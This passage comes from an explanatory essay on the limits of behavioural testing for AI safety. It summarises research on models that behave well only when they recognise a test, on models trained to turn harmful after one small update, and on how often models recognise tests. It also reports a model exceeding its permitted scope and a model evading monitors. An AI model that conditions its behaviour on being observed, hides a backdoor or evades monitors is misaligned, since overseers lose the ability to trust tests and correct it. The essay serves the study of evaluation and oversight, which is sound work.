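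The trigger for bad behaviour could also be a sign that nobody is testing the model. In *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) argues that behavioural tests can't distinguish an aligned model from one that behaves well only during tests. The argument applies to any model whose behaviour depends on cues that are more common in tests than in use. This dependence may be strategic or an accident of training, as when a model learns to refuse only requests in the format of a benchmark.

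The theorem assumes that testers observe a finite set of interactions, that models can respond to cues about testing, and that there are two models that behave identically in all the tested interactions but differently elsewhere. It follows that the tests can't distinguish these two models. This conclusion depends almost entirely on the third assumption, since two models that behave identically in every test produce the same test results by definition. The proof would also hold for models that ignore cues, but cues make it more plausible that such a pair exists.

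Santos-Grueiro illustrates this with simulated agents that cross a grid containing lava. In the test layouts, blue guardrails always line the safe bridge, while in deployment half of the layouts have none. One agent always avoids the lava. The other takes the safe path when it detects guardrails and a risky shortcut when it doesn't. Over 100,000 test runs each, the first agent failed 0.009% of the time and the second 0.008%. In deployment, the first failed 0.024% of the time and the second 48.4%. More test runs of the same kind wouldn't have revealed this difference, because the test never included layouts without guardrails.

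A more practical result in the paper limits how far behaviour can differ between testing and use. With *I* for the information that a model's input carries about whether it is in a test (measured in natural units), and tests and real use equally likely, the probability of any action can differ by at most:

$$\sqrt{2I}$$

If the best possible guess from the input is right 55% of the time, *I* can be as low as 0.005, and the difference is at most ten percentage points. That limit is too loose to be useful for a failure rate of one in 1,000. To keep the difference below 0.1 percentage points, the best possible guess would have to be right no more than about 50.05% of the time. Tests therefore have to be almost indistinguishable from real use for this argument to support a guarantee about rare failures.

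Santos-Grueiro also trained a version of Llama-3.2-3B to output "refuse" under a system prompt that announced an evaluation and "comply" under one that announced deployment. On new requests, it followed this rule every time. But with reworded system prompts, the model gave the intended label in only 15.9% of 2,880 cases and neither label in two thirds of them. The experiment shows that a model can switch its behaviour on an explicit signal, but it is little evidence that the difference would persist across varied tests. A tester who tried the deployment prompt would also have noticed the switch immediately.

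### Models that change after one update

A guarantee covers a fixed system, but developers keep training their models after testing them. In *Hair-Trigger Alignment*, Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) prove that two models can give the same response to every possible input and still behave very differently after the same small update.

Two models that behave identically in testing can behave differently after the same further training. Suppose two tiny models each multiply their input by two weights. The first has weights of 1 and 1, and the second has weights of 10 and 0.1, so both return their input unchanged. Suppose each is then trained for one step, with a step size of 0.01, on a single example in which an input of 1 should give an output of 0. The step changes each weight in proportion to the other. The first model's weights both become 0.99, so it returns about 0.98 for an input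 of 1. The second model's weights become 9.999 and 0, so it returns 0 for every input. No test of the original models' outputs could have predicted this difference, because both models computed the same function.

For a larger network, Bakman and colleagues rescale two adjacent layers in a similar way, so that a single training step produces a forbidden response of their choice. The proof covers a simplified network with linear final layers and needs some mild conditions on the training data. With *V* for the batch of training data, θ for the original weights and θ′ for the altered ones, the result has this form:

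$$\forall V\;\exists\theta':\quad f_{\theta'}=f_{\theta}\ \text{ and one step on } V \text{ makes } f_{\theta'} \text{ give a forbidden response}$$

In the proof, the altered weights depend on the batch, so the theorem doesn't show that any single model goes wrong after every update. But the company needs a claim that covers every update it might make to its own model, and querying the current version can't establish that even for one known batch.

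To try this with language models, the researchers trained Llama-3.2-3B and Mistral-7B towards two goals at once: respond safely now, and respond harmfully after one training step on 32 harmless examples from Alpaca, a public set of instructions. They then applied a single step with various harmless data. The table gives the share of responses to AdvBench's harmful requests that an automated judge rated safe:

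| Model | Before the update | Same Alpaca examples | Other Alpaca examples | Dolly (instructions) | GSM8K (mathematics) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Llama | 98% | 97% | 97% | 99% | 98% |
| Altered Llama | 95% | 9% | 9% | 22% | 92% |
| Ordinary Mistral | 85% | 81% | 85% | 79% | 79% |
| Altered Mistral | 95% | 4% | 23% | 8% | 85% |

The hidden behaviour therefore carried over to similar training data but hardly at all to mathematics problems. In a separate privacy experiment, the altered Llama revealed none of the protected information before the update and all of it afterwards. The method worked with training steps of 0.001 and 0.0001, but with steps of 0.00001 the models already failed many safety tests before the update and barely changed after it.

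Unlike the models in the theorem, the altered language models weren't identical to safe ones on every input, so a thorough enough test might have exposed them. Bakman and colleagues respond that a dishonest developer could add any known benchmark to the training data to make sure the model passes. Their results show what someone with control over training could hide. They don't claim that ordinary training produces such models, and the ordinary models in the table stayed fairly stable.

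### How often models recognise tests

Current models pick up signs of testing, and this part of the worst-case arguments has the most empirical support. Developers usually measure it by searching a model's written reasoning for statements that it may be in a test, which misses any recognition the model doesn't write down. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites an example from the UK AI Security Institute. When testers asked after each interaction, Claude Opus 4.6 identified 45.5% of test contexts, up from 12.5% for Opus 4.5. But the rate at which the models mentioned testing unprompted fell from 11.0% for Opus 4.5 to 2.3% for Opus 4.6.

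Recent system cards also describe models recognising tests. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 recognised tests and reasoned about grading at significant rates, sometimes without saying so. Anthropic also found that Claude Sonnet 5 explicitly mentioned testing significantly more often than earlier models did. The card for GPT-6.2 Astra, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026), reports more signs of test recognition than in GPT-6 Astra.

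A model that recognises a test may behave differently in deployment, which raises doubts about one of OpenAI's main results for GPT-6 Astra. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI built a test of whether models exceed their permitted scope when a task is hard or impossible. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases and Astra in none. But *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that Astra's reasoning discussed how it would be graded in at least half of the runs. The remaining runs are still evidence of better behaviour, unless Astra also recognised those as tests without saying so.

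Recognising a test doesn't necessarily change what a model does. In 2025, Anthropic suppressed internal features of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that seemed to represent fake or suspicious content. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* reports that misaligned behaviour then increased in some cases, but the model remained at least as aligned as its predecessors. Donnelly and colleagues cite other work in which adding or removing statements about testing had little or no effect on open-weight models' answers.

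These partial effects weaken a guarantee much less than the worst case does. Suppose a model leaks addresses only when it doesn't recognise a test, and it recognises a share *g* of tests, whatever their content. Its leak rate in deployment is at most 1/(1 − *g*) times its rate in testing, which is the earlier bound with *k* = 1/(1 − *g*). After 520 clean prompts, the upper limit on the deployment rate is 1.1% if *g* is 50%, 5.7% if it is 90% and 57% if it is 99%. The impossibility results describe models for which *g* is at or very near 100%. The measurements show that *g* is well above zero for some models and tests, but nobody can yet measure it reliably.

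Donnelly and colleagues built a model organism, a model trained to have a property for study. They trained Qwen3.5-27B to put the symbol § in its answer whenever it recognised an evaluation, without mentioning evaluation in its reasoning. They then used the presence or absence of the symbol as a label to check methods that read internal activations. They scored each method by how often it ranked a response with the symbol above one without it, so guessing would score 0.5.

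None of the methods was reliable. Across four benchmarks, the best simple probe had a median score of 0.66. The best version of a technique that translates activations into words reached 0.72, and the best version of one that trains a copy of the model to answer questions about activations reached 0.63. The researchers picked these versions after seeing the results, so the scores are probably somewhat too high.

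The label also has weaknesses. The model produced the symbol for nearly 100% of questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, but for only 5% of the harmful requests in HarmBench and 15% of real user conversations. It seems to have learned to recognise exam questions more than safety tests. A method that detected suspicion about a harmful request could therefore score badly against this label. Even so, the results mean that testers don't yet have the probe of known accuracy that Srivastava's solution requires.

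### Measures that carry a guarantee into use

The most direct remedy is to draw test inputs at random from real traffic, which supports the assumption that *k* is close to 1 and removes many of the cues that distinguish a test from real use. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a simulation on more than 54,000 of the company's own coding tasks, which is better evidence about everyday use than a scenario staged to tempt the model. In the simulation, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol.

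Prompts taken from real traffic don't represent typical use if testers select the hard ones. OpenAI built its production benchmarks around conversations that earlier models had handled badly, and warns that the error rates don't represent average use. Even a random sample describes only past traffic. People may use a new model differently, attackers will look for new weaknesses, and a new product has no traffic to sample.

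A company can also restrict what the system accepts, so that customers can't send anything outside the tested class. Suppose the help desk replaces free text with a menu of ten requests, keeps the rest of the context fixed, and tests all ten equally often. Each request makes up a tenth of the test, so none can be more than ten times as common in deployment as in the test. The company then knows that *k* is at most 10, and 520 clean tests give an upper limit of 5.7% however customers behave. If the company kept free text but accepted only English questions about orders, it would keep out Portuguese messages, but it wouldn't limit how often customers send the rare English questions that cause leaks.

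If the company knows that the risk is below ε for every input in the class, it doesn't need to know *k*, because the average risk is then below ε under any distribution of those inputs. A program that blocks every listed address therefore gives the same protection whether its users are customers or scammers. Restricting use is most valuable when combined with such a guarantee.

After release, a company can sample real traffic instead of assuming what it will look like. If it checks 299 randomly chosen conversations from a week and finds no leaks, it can say with 95% confidence that the leak rate that week was below 1%. It still has to assume that next week will be similar, and monitoring finds some failures only after they have done harm. Monitoring also depends on the monitor catching failures. OpenAI now monitors all external use of Astra that involves tools, but it found in its own tests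 that Astra could sometimes evade internal monitors when researchers instructed it to.

Inspecting a model's internals could support the assumption that good behaviour in a test doesn't depend on recognising the test, but at present it gives warnings more than assurance. Anthropic made sensible use of such a warning when it withheld the full results of one set of tests for Claude Haiku 4.5 (quoted in Willison, 2025). The model had mentioned being in a test so often that Anthropic didn't trust the results to represent real situations.

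Repeating the certification after each change ensures that the evidence describes the system in use. The altered models in *Hair-Trigger Alignment* failed openly after the update, so retesting also exposes their hidden behaviour, as long as the new tests use fresh prompts and can detect the forbidden responses.

The amount of testing depends on how often the system changes. If the company releases 50 versions a year and wants 95% confidence that every version it certifies fails less than 1% of the time, then by the union bound each version must pass 688 test prompts without a failure, or 34,400 prompts in total. That is feasible for a help desk, but a model that updates its own weights while it works would need a new certificate after every update. The company would instead have to prove something about the updates themselves or stop the model from learning between tests.
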